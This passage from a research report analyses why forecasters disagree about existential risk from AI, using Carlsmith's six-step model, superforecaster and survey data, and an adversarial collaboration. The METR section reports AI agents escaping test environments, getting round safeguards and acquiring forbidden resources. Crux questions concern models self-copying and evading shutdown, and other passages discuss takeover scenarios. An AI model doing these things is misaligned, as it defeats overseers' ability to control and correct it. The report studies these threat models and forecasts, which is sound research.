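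Opinions about timelines have also changed since then. Aschenbrenner gave the systems a 25% chance of arriving by 2070. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that by 2024 he was giving 2027 as the date for AI that beats humans at every economically valuable task. If the nine people now agreed about timelines and kept their other answers, the leading factor would change again, to high-impact failures, with a 30% share, followed by alignment at 27% and disempowerment at 26%.

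### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters about the same six steps. They first answered alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The figures below are the medians of those final answers. A share is negative where the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith.

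| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 100% |

Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment is 8 times the superforecasters', and the products of all six steps differ by a factor of 24.6. Disempowerment therefore accounts for 65% of the difference on a log scale (log 8 divided by log 24.6).

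The clearest evidence against treating alignment as the dominant factor is that the superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, and still thought catastrophe was much less likely. With Carlsmith's figure for alignment, the product of their six estimates would have fallen to 0.14%, and the gap would have widened from 25-fold to 36-fold. With Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment instead, their product would have risen to 1.7%, a third of Carlsmith's.

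The two sets of numbers are close for the first four steps. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps gives the chance that power-seeking AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They disagree about what would happen afterwards. Carlsmith put the chance that such failures would lead to humanity's permanent loss of power at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. The superforecasters were also much less sure than Carlsmith that losing power would be an existential catastrophe.

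A government worried about trillion-dollar accidents could therefore make much the same plans with either estimate. But the two estimates differ enormously on extinction, and alignment researchers could not tell the government which to believe.

Other capable forecasters who read Carlsmith's argument gave much higher estimates. Samotsvety, a group that includes some superforecasters, discussed the paper over several weekly meetings. In 2022, eleven of its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25% overall, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. Their answers on whether AI would transform the world by 2100 ranged only from 45% to 99.5%. Even if the same people gave the highest and lowest answers to both questions, timelines could explain only a factor of about 2.2, while the answers on takeover differ by a factor of about 30. The group did not publish figures for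 the steps in between, so we can't tell from their disagreement whether alignment or disempowerment matters more.

### When the steps and the total disagree

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the probability of all six steps together, their median answer was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps.

This need not mean that anyone was inconsistent, because the product of the median answers can differ from the median overall estimate. Suppose three forecasters consider a chain of three steps. Each gives 90% to a different step and 10% to each of the other two, so each has an overall estimate of 0.9%. The median answer to every step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 0.1%, a ninth of the estimate all three forecasters share.

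One person's overall estimate can also differ from the product of their estimates for each step. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%. One possible reason is what critics of long chains call the multi-stage fallacy. Forecasters may not fully imagine that all the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid very high figures at each step, which makes the product too low. Good Judgment's survey invited people to say whether their product differed from the probability they would have given without breaking the question down.

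The shares divide up a 25-fold gap between the products, but the totals that Carlsmith and the superforecasters actually gave, 5% and 1%, differ only fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the disagreement that the table divides among the six steps is missing from the totals. This is a problem for the single-domain claim because we don't know which steps account for the missing half. Disempowerment is less important than it looks if the missing half all belongs to it, but the ranking may be about right if the superforecasters were too cautious at every step.

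In answer to two further questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 2.4%. The same group's answers therefore support 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%, although the last figure allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe.

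The 40% is also half of what they gave for Carlsmith's timelines step. The two questions define the AI differently, so both answers could be right, but it is hard to say whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. Two groups that agree about timelines could easily appear to disagree by a factor of two if one was asked about "AGI" and the other about Carlsmith's "APS systems".

### Froolow's survey

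*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Froolow, a health economist by background, uses a survey of people in online communities that discuss AI risk. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that someone invents AGI, so it had no timelines step. It also had no 2070 deadline, and it added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

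| Step, assuming the ones before it | All 42 | 14 experts | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | −5% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% | 8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 23% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 2% |
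| Containment fails, and practically all of humanity loses power for good | 57.0% | 75.9% | 62% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 10% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | 100% |

Containment, the fifth step, here means fighting, confining or bargaining with an AI that misbehaves, so it is close to Carlsmith's disempowerment step. Containment accounts for 62% of the gap, while alignment accounts for 8%. Using the experts' figure for alignment would raise the whole group's product only from 18.7% to 19.4%, while using their figure for containment instead would raise it to 24.9%.

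The table understates how much the 14 experts differ from everyone else, because the averages for all 42 people include them. Without the experts, the other 28 average roughly 46% for the failure of containment and 14% for the total. Containment accounts for about 64% of this larger gap, almost the same share as in the table.

Froolow concluded that advocates who want non-experts to worry more about AI have little to gain by arguing that alignment will be tricky, because non-experts already agree. In Froolow's view, they should argue instead that a misaligned AI would be hard to contain.

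I would be careful about applying this to real sceptics, because both groups were already worried. When Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the average answers were 23% for everyone and 39% for the experts, so the survey is evidence about what separates the worried from the very worried. Froolow also found that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, so they could have given similar figures while disagreeing about the substance. Still, the superforecasters were far less worried than either group was on average, and they disagreed with Carlsmith at much the same step.

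The small gap between averages could also hide large disagreements inside each group. Froolow explored these with a simulation that picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers, and repeats the process 5,000 times. The figure for alignment might therefore come from one person and the figure for containment from another. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method in 2018 to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no alien civilisations.

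About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean, which very small risks pull down sharply because it averages on a logarithmic scale. For example, the geometric mean of 0.01% and 50% is about 0.7%, while the ordinary mean is 25%.

One objection is that the shuffling breaks up views that belong together. The ten products in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers have an ordinary mean of 10.6%. The mean falls to 5.6% if any answer to one step can combine with any answer to the others, because Kokotajlo's six high figures then rarely end up in the same product. Froolow acknowledged that the method breaks down when answers are strongly correlated. To check the effect, Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, which raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 2.3%.

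A second objection matters more for the headline figure of 1.6%, which uses a different average from the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean is the right figure to act on, and it was about 9.6% in the shuffled simulation and 17.3% when each person's answers were kept together. So the choice of average explains most of the difference between 1.6% and the more familiar, higher estimates. Froolow put less weight on the 1.6% than on the spread of risks and on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

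Froolow separated the simulated risks below 3% from those above 35% and compared the answers behind them to see which factor best distinguished the two groups. Many of the low risks had a low figure for alignment difficulty, but almost none of the high ones did, so learning that the figure is 20% or less would be strong evidence of a low-risk world. A high figure is much less informative, because the risk can still be low for other reasons.

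Froolow nevertheless judged that containment would tell us more than any other step, apart from the one about deliberate misuse, but the essay is inconsistent on this. The contest draft of *'Dissolving' AI Risk* calls alignment the best early way to tell the two worlds apart, in both its summary and its conclusion. The published version names containment in its summary and alignment in its conclusion, so the answer evidently wasn't obvious even to Froolow, who had done the calculations.

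### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly proposed new lists of factors rather than collecting new answers to the old one. The choice of list can change the estimate a good deal. In a follow-up to the 2022 essay, Froolow used the same survey answers but allowed for researchers solving alignment before a catastrophe can happen. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

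*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from four ways humanity might survive. Science might hit a barrier that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and deal with dangerous systems (oversight). Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failing, each given that the earlier ones have failed.

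Someone who gives each route a 50% chance of working gets a risk of about 6%, and someone who gives each a 20% chance gets 41%. A very low estimate requires a lot of confidence in at least one route, but optimists can disagree about which. One may trust alignment and another oversight. Similarly, one of Carlsmith's two most sceptical reviewers gave a tiny figure for alignment, and the other gave one for disempowerment. A worried person who compared estimates with each optimist would find a different dominant factor each time.

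Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, use four other factors. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within a given period. The second, p₂, is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first can't be corrected if they later go wrong. The risk is

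p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that goes wrong later. Here AI can take over and still be good for people, so alignment comes after the takeover and decides how it turns out. Carlsmith's six-step model instead puts alignment difficulty early, where it affects whether a takeover happens at all.

The economists illustrate the formula with nine sets of numbers, chosen to match the overall estimates of well-known people and groups. Three of the sets give similar totals.

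| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Machines of loving grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Grok will know better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Suppose people with these three views all learned that the chance of initial misalignment was 50%. Their estimates of the risk, which were almost the same when they disagreed about alignment, would become 19%, 23% and 44%.

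Calculating shares from all nine sets of numbers wouldn't show what the well-known people disagree on, because Growiec and Prettner made up the values themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to anyone. To their knowledge, nobody had yet asked experts for estimates of these four factors. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, tries to state every assumption behind that figure, but one person's assumptions can't show what divides people. For that, researchers need to ask people on both sides the same questions and find out which answers would change their minds.

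## What do studies of the disagreement itself find?

In spring 2023, researchers asked 11 AI sceptics and 11 people worried about AI to spend eight weeks looking for the questions that divided them. Later, one researcher surveyed AI experts about common objections to AI safety, and a team compared the arguments of guests on a popular podcast.

Across these studies, no single factor divides the two sides. Alignment nearly decides the question for people who are already worried, but the median sceptic in the 2023 study would not have changed their estimate if someone had solved it. The two sides disagree more sharply about how fast AI will change the world, but they would still be far apart if they agreed on that.

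### The search for a question that would settle it

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many of them were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

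The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Carlsmith's broader definition could also cover a permanent takeover by AI systems that left billions of people alive and fed, which the forecasters had to exclude.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31, reading, making forecasts, arguing on an online forum and meeting their opponents in video calls. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of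 GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate well. In a survey at the end, each group could list most of the other's main arguments. But the sceptics left out a possibly important one, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' first argument was that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. A participant called these "default-failure" and "default-success" reasoning. They can lead equally confident people to opposite conclusions, as with the six steps at 60%. People who reason in these two ways don't use the same list of factors, so it isn't clear how much of their disagreement any one factor explains.

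Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. All but one had a deadline of around 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes.

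The first of the study's two measures, value of information, is how much one person can expect to learn from an answer. The published examples fit the standard formula from information theory:

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

In the formula, p is the person's current estimate of the risk, c is the chance of a yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates the person would hold after a yes and after a no. The function H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures uncertainty, which is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The formula therefore gives the uncertainty that the answer would on average remove.

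Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Finding out would remove about 2% of her uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen.

The concerned group's best questions were typically worth about 2% of the maximum. Their top question, worth 2.4% to the median participant, was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. A question about war between major powers was worth 2.0%. Questions about dangerous AI abilities and a theoretical solution to alignment also ranked highly.

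For the sceptics, the top question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. That question was worth 1.15% of the maximum. The next two were whether technology capable of killing everyone was on the way, and whether an AI would swing an election on its own initiative. The two groups shared none of their top five questions. Some popular topics, such as faster American economic growth and laws that require AI testing, were worth nothing to the median person in either group.

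Each group would gain the most information from learning that people who think like them had changed their minds. This doesn't identify a disputed factor, because it leaves open what evidence would have persuaded those people. It suggests that a discovery in alignment research would persuade the sceptics only if people they trust found it convincing.

### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

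The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The question that scored highest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild".

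Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen the gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, because Yael's would rise much more. A no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combined the two people's odds into a 22% chance of a yes, and so expected the answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which they described as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48.

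That figure depends on the scale. The study's measure of disagreement uses logarithms as well as differences. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%. On the logarithmic scale used for the six-step estimates, answering the question would close only about 1.5% of the gap.

Yael's 22.9% is already an average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by how likely Yael thinks a yes is, and Blake's 0.2% is the same kind of average. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, the average gap in percentage points after the answer would therefore equal today's gap. The gap shrinks only because Yael thinks a yes, the bad sign, is more likely than Blake does.

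The study gives an invented example of a question that would settle almost all of a disagreement. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice thinks the growth has a 1% chance of happening and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. Learning whether the growth happened would remove about 99% of their disagreement. The single-domain claim requires this kind of disagreement, in which people agree about what would follow from each answer and differ only about which answer is right.

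Nobody in the study found a single question that settled the disagreement. The question about dangerous abilities narrowed the disagreement more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the runner-up did so for seven. That made it the most widely shared crux, but it left about 95% of the median pair's disagreement in place.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests this is unsurprising, because if one question could bring together people who disagree a lot, they would already disagree less. That isn't always true. Alice and Bob disagree by a factor of forty, and one question would settle their disagreement.

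The deadline is a better explanation for the low figure. An answer in 2030 can give only limited information about a catastrophe that might come as late as 2100. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. And because the researchers tested each question separately, several surprising answers together might have closed much more of the gap. The study is therefore good evidence that no single short-term question decides the disagreement, but it doesn't rule out a long-run factor that dominates it.

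### If both sides accepted the same answer

Value of discrimination gives little weight to answers that nobody expects. The single-domain claim depends instead on how much of the gap would remain if both sides accepted the same answer. The last column below, added for this report, estimates this roughly from the study's published medians by dividing the concerned group's median by the sceptics'.

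| If this happened | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe (concerned / sceptics) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | – | 25% / 0.1% | 250 |
| By 2030, experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 20 |
| By 2030, evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 25 |
| By 2030, AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 13 |
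| By 2030, the computing needed for top performance in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 107 |
| By 2070, the world economy grows more than 15% in a year | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | 52 |

The second row is the best evidence for alignment as the deciding factor. An accepted solution would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 2%, closing more than nine tenths of the gap with the sceptics in percentage points and a little under half on a logarithmic scale. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.1%. Both groups gave a solution the same 5% chance, so they disagree about how much it matters, not whether it will come soon.

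So alignment is clearly a crux for the concerned group, but the sceptics seem to have other reasons for their low estimates. The row doesn't show how the sceptics would react to bad news, such as strong evidence that nobody could align a very capable system. Also, the concerned team would choose the experts who judged the solution, and the sceptics might not trust them.

Evidence of dangerous abilities would raise the sceptics' median tenfold and leave the concerned group's unchanged. Many sceptics had little faith in theoretical arguments but said they would take a demonstration seriously. Most of the expected convergence, though, comes from the case where no such evidence appears, because both groups thought it unlikely to appear and several years without these abilities would reassure the concerned group.

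Of the events in the table, only the mass killings would move both medians towards each other, and that result is fragile. When participants spent ten minutes on the question instead of an hour, the medians were 37% and 0.32%, a ratio of 116 instead of 13. All the ratios come from small groups, and the person whose answer is the median can change from one question to the next. The ratios are good enough to separate a large effect from a small one, but not to rank events whose ratios are close.

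Two METR reports provide more recent evidence on the question about dangerous abilities. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents in which agents knowingly went beyond what their users wanted. Examples include breaking out of closed test environments, getting round safeguards and acquiring resources that were off limits. The progress report also notes that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks.

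Incidents like these are relevant to the parts of the question about acquiring resources and escaping control. They aren't enough for a yes, which would require evaluators to conclude that models have all three abilities outside the laboratory. Participants also foresaw that a yes might not mean much. One sceptic pointed out that models might only barely have the abilities, and that people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards. Some concerned participants would even have found a yes slightly reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were catching such behaviour in time.

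### Disagreements about the long run

The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar median probabilities that very capable AI would arrive by 2100, 90% and 88% respectively, so their differences on this question explain essentially none of the gap.

The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics saying it would never happen. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and a shortage of useful training data. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or because people had decided against it. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

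Their forecasts moved closer together when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group expected most of the danger soon, with 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% after that. The sceptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.)

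This makes timing look central to the disagreement, but the wide range of harms hides some of it, because the groups can agree fairly closely that something bad will happen while expecting very different things. The concerned group put the chance of a large fall in well-being by 2100 through human misuse of AI at 2%, against the sceptics' 4%. For AI deliberately causing extinction, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

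Another pair of forecasts gives a rough breakdown of the original gap. The concerned group's median chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Their starting estimates for existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%. If an existential catastrophe would almost always involve deaths on that scale, these figures imply that the concerned group saw a 78% chance of such mass deaths leading to existential catastrophe, and the sceptics a 10% chance. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for a little over a third of the original gap, and disagreement about whether the mass deaths would happen at all accounts for the rest.

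Rosenberg and colleagues identify four issues behind the long-run disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to far exceed humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

The list comes from participants' forecasts and explanations, and the researchers didn't measure how much each issue contributes. Only the second issue is mainly about alignment. The third matters so much partly because an event that left a few million survivors might not count as an existential catastrophe under the study's definition. Someone who used Carlsmith's definition could ignore survivors in remote places and ask only whether humanity had permanently lost power.

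The four issues may also have a common source. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from what tends to happen to a species when a more intelligent one arrives, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely alongside something much smarter.

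A difference like this could act as a single deciding issue, since it would push someone's answers to all four questions in the same direction. It would also explain why reviewers of Carlsmith's paper who were optimistic about one step tended to be optimistic about the others. But it would count against the single-domain claim, because how far to trust a long theoretical argument is a general question about evidence, and alignment researchers have no special expertise in answering it.

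### Tools, agents and competing explanations

Field looked for similar patterns among people who work on AI and emailed 1,090 of them, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied. Two thirds of the final sample of 111 were academics, 16% were from industry and 9% were from AI safety. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, read one of four short texts about AI, and then rated the statements again.

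Their beliefs tended to fall into two groups, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated also tended to think future AI would be a tool without goals of its own that we could always switch off. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

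The bundles sound like two positions on alignment, but the average answers from each profession suggest something else.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
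| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics were only 0.36 points apart on whether self-preservation drives would emerge, but 1.64 points apart on whether people could always turn a badly behaved AI off. They also differed by more than a point on both statements about whether AGI is near or within reach of current methods. AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The off-switch result fits the comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, who differed more about whether people could stop dangerous AI than about whether anyone would build it. But only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the exact differences deserve little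 weight.

Field offers another explanation, that many sceptics don't know the research. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Respondents who knew the theory better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. None of the four texts had a clear effect on opinions. The 2023 collaboration is a tougher test of Field's explanation and counts against it. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

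Surveying people on whether they agree with fixed statements can miss the reasoning that connects those statements. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied that reasoning in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's arguments into premises, including unstated ones, and to classify the premises as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for where the two were incompatible. The speakers did not need to have debated each other.

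A point of conflict is called a root if it doesn't depend on any other, and a derivative if it would disappear once its root was resolved. On existential risk, 40% of the roots were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% were disputes about present facts, and 11% were about values. Facts were a larger share of the premises, at 39%. People on both sides mostly want the same outcome and agree about much of the current evidence, but they disagree about how AI will develop and what it will cause.

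The results offer some support for the idea of a single deciding issue, at least within individual pairs of arguments. Koçak and colleagues found 12,761 roots in about 7,500 pairs, so on average a pair had fewer than two independent points of disagreement. This is partly because the arguments were short, usually with four to seven premises. Counting roots also doesn't show how much each one matters to anyone's estimate of the risk.

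The points of conflict were much more varied across the whole debate. The researchers found 32 causal stories on the pessimistic side and 38 on the optimistic side. The most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for people, came from only 12 speakers. Optimists argued that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence, that AI lacks the drives evolution gave to animals, or that progress will be gradual enough to manage. An alignment researcher who refuted the second argument would still not have answered the first or third.

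Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate as "design versus emergence". Optimists think AI's makers can predict and control it, while pessimists expect abilities and failures that nobody foresaw. This resembles Field's distinction between tools and agents, and finding a similar divide with such different methods is a reason to take it seriously. But the divide is very broad. It covers alignment, control and how quickly new abilities appear, so people who agree that it is the central issue could still disagree about which specialists to ask.

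### Speed of progress as the deciding factor

Besides alignment, the strongest candidate for the deciding factor is the speed of AI progress, which the AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with the "normal technology" view. The question is how much of the gap in risk estimates would close if both sides agreed on how sharply progress will accelerate.

One disputed factor may explain much of the disagreement between two prominent figures, Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has put it below 1%. Koçak and colleagues found three root disagreements in their podcast arguments. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that safety measures can keep pace, and Yampolskiy does not. They also disagree about whether many well-behaved AI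 systems could make disasters recoverable, and whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to AI. Four further disagreements derive from the one about gradual progress. Settling that one would therefore remove five of their seven disagreements, though the other two root disagreements could still lead them to different conclusions.

Speed also separated the two groups in the 2023 collaboration more clearly than almost anything else. The researchers asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, several times its usual rate. The concerned group gave probabilities from 15% to 75%, and the sceptics from 0.1% to 11.2%. This question was more informative to the concerned group than any with a 2030 deadline.

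But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5%. Ten participants thought explosive growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would be powerful enough to threaten humanity. Others reasoned that if AI was doing so much useful work and everyone was still alive, people must have found a way to control it.

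If explosive growth happened, the medians would be 26% and 0.5%. That is still a 52-fold difference, so agreeing on this sign of rapid change would close a little over a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale. In the invented example, Alice and Bob would have agreed almost completely after the same kind of news. The real participants disagreed both about whether the growth would happen and about what it would mean.

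Economic growth is an imperfect test of takeoff speed, since a rapid jump in AI ability might not appear in the economy for years, or might cause a catastrophe first. A sudden 100-fold fall in the computing power AI needs is a closer test, and participants tended to read it as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. They mostly agreed that it would be bad news, but it would raise the concerned group's median risk estimate to 32% and the sceptics' to only 0.3%, closing about 15% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

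These figures probably understate the role of speed, because one month of fast progress wouldn't convince every sceptic that AI was about to far exceed human ability. The sceptics' median date of 2450 for AI becoming the main force in the world suggests that they expect a very slow transition, but it may also reflect their confidence that people will choose to keep AI under control. The study can't separate these two explanations, and Rosenberg and colleagues list the long delay in the sceptics' forecasts among the things that still need explaining.

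## When would settling one factor settle the whole?

The single-domain claim concludes that someone who knows the dominant factor knows enough to judge the whole risk. Whether that is true depends on how the factors are related, not on who disagrees about them. If a catastrophe requires a step that will almost certainly never happen, nobody needs to study the other steps. If all the other steps are practically certain, the risk is about equal to the probability of the one still in doubt. And if one factor strongly affects the rest, as the speed of AI progress might, we can infer a lot about them from it.

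Proof that alignment is easy would come closer to settling the question than proof that it is hard. It would remove most of the risk from misaligned AI, no matter whose estimates we use, whereas estimates would still range from under 1% to over 75% if alignment were proved hard.

### A necessary step close to zero

When a catastrophe needs several steps, it can't be more likely than the least likely step. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2070. If engineers found a barrier that cut this chance to 1%, the risk of a catastrophe through his six steps would be at most 1%, whatever anyone thought about alignment, weapons or governments.

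The opposite discovery would settle much less. If researchers proved that alignment was hard, Carlsmith's 40% for that step would become 100%, and his total would rise from 5% to 13%. The 40% could fall a thousandfold and bring the total close to zero, but it can only rise to two and a half times its size. No single step can bring the total close to 100% unless the other steps are already close to certain.

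This gives sceptics an advantage. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on an online forum, lists positions that would each be enough to dismiss the worry about superintelligent AI, so a sceptic needs only one of them to be right. But the sceptic has to be very sure of that one. Someone who is 60% confident that AI could never overpower humanity can conclude only that the risk is at most 40%.

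Refuting an argument for a step also doesn't show that the step won't happen. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems meant to show that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. If the challenges succeed, those theorems give us no reason to expect power-seeking, but there may still be other reasons to expect it. Someone who lost faith in the theorems might lower their probability for that step from 80% to 40%, which would only halve their overall probability of catastrophe.

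In the search for alien life, the chance that life begins on a suitable planet could settle the whole question. The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share that have planets, the number of suitable planets around each, the chances that life, intelligence and detectable technology develop, and how long civilisations last. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the usual best guesses with ranges, the origin of life was by far the most uncertain term. Life might begin almost anywhere with the right chemistry, or it might depend on a molecular accident so rare that it happened only once.

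A simplified version shows what a biologist could settle. Suppose one suitable planet forms in the galaxy each year. If life begins there, the chance that it leads to a detectable civilisation is between 1 in 100,000 and 100%, and the civilisation lasts between 100 years and 10 billion years.

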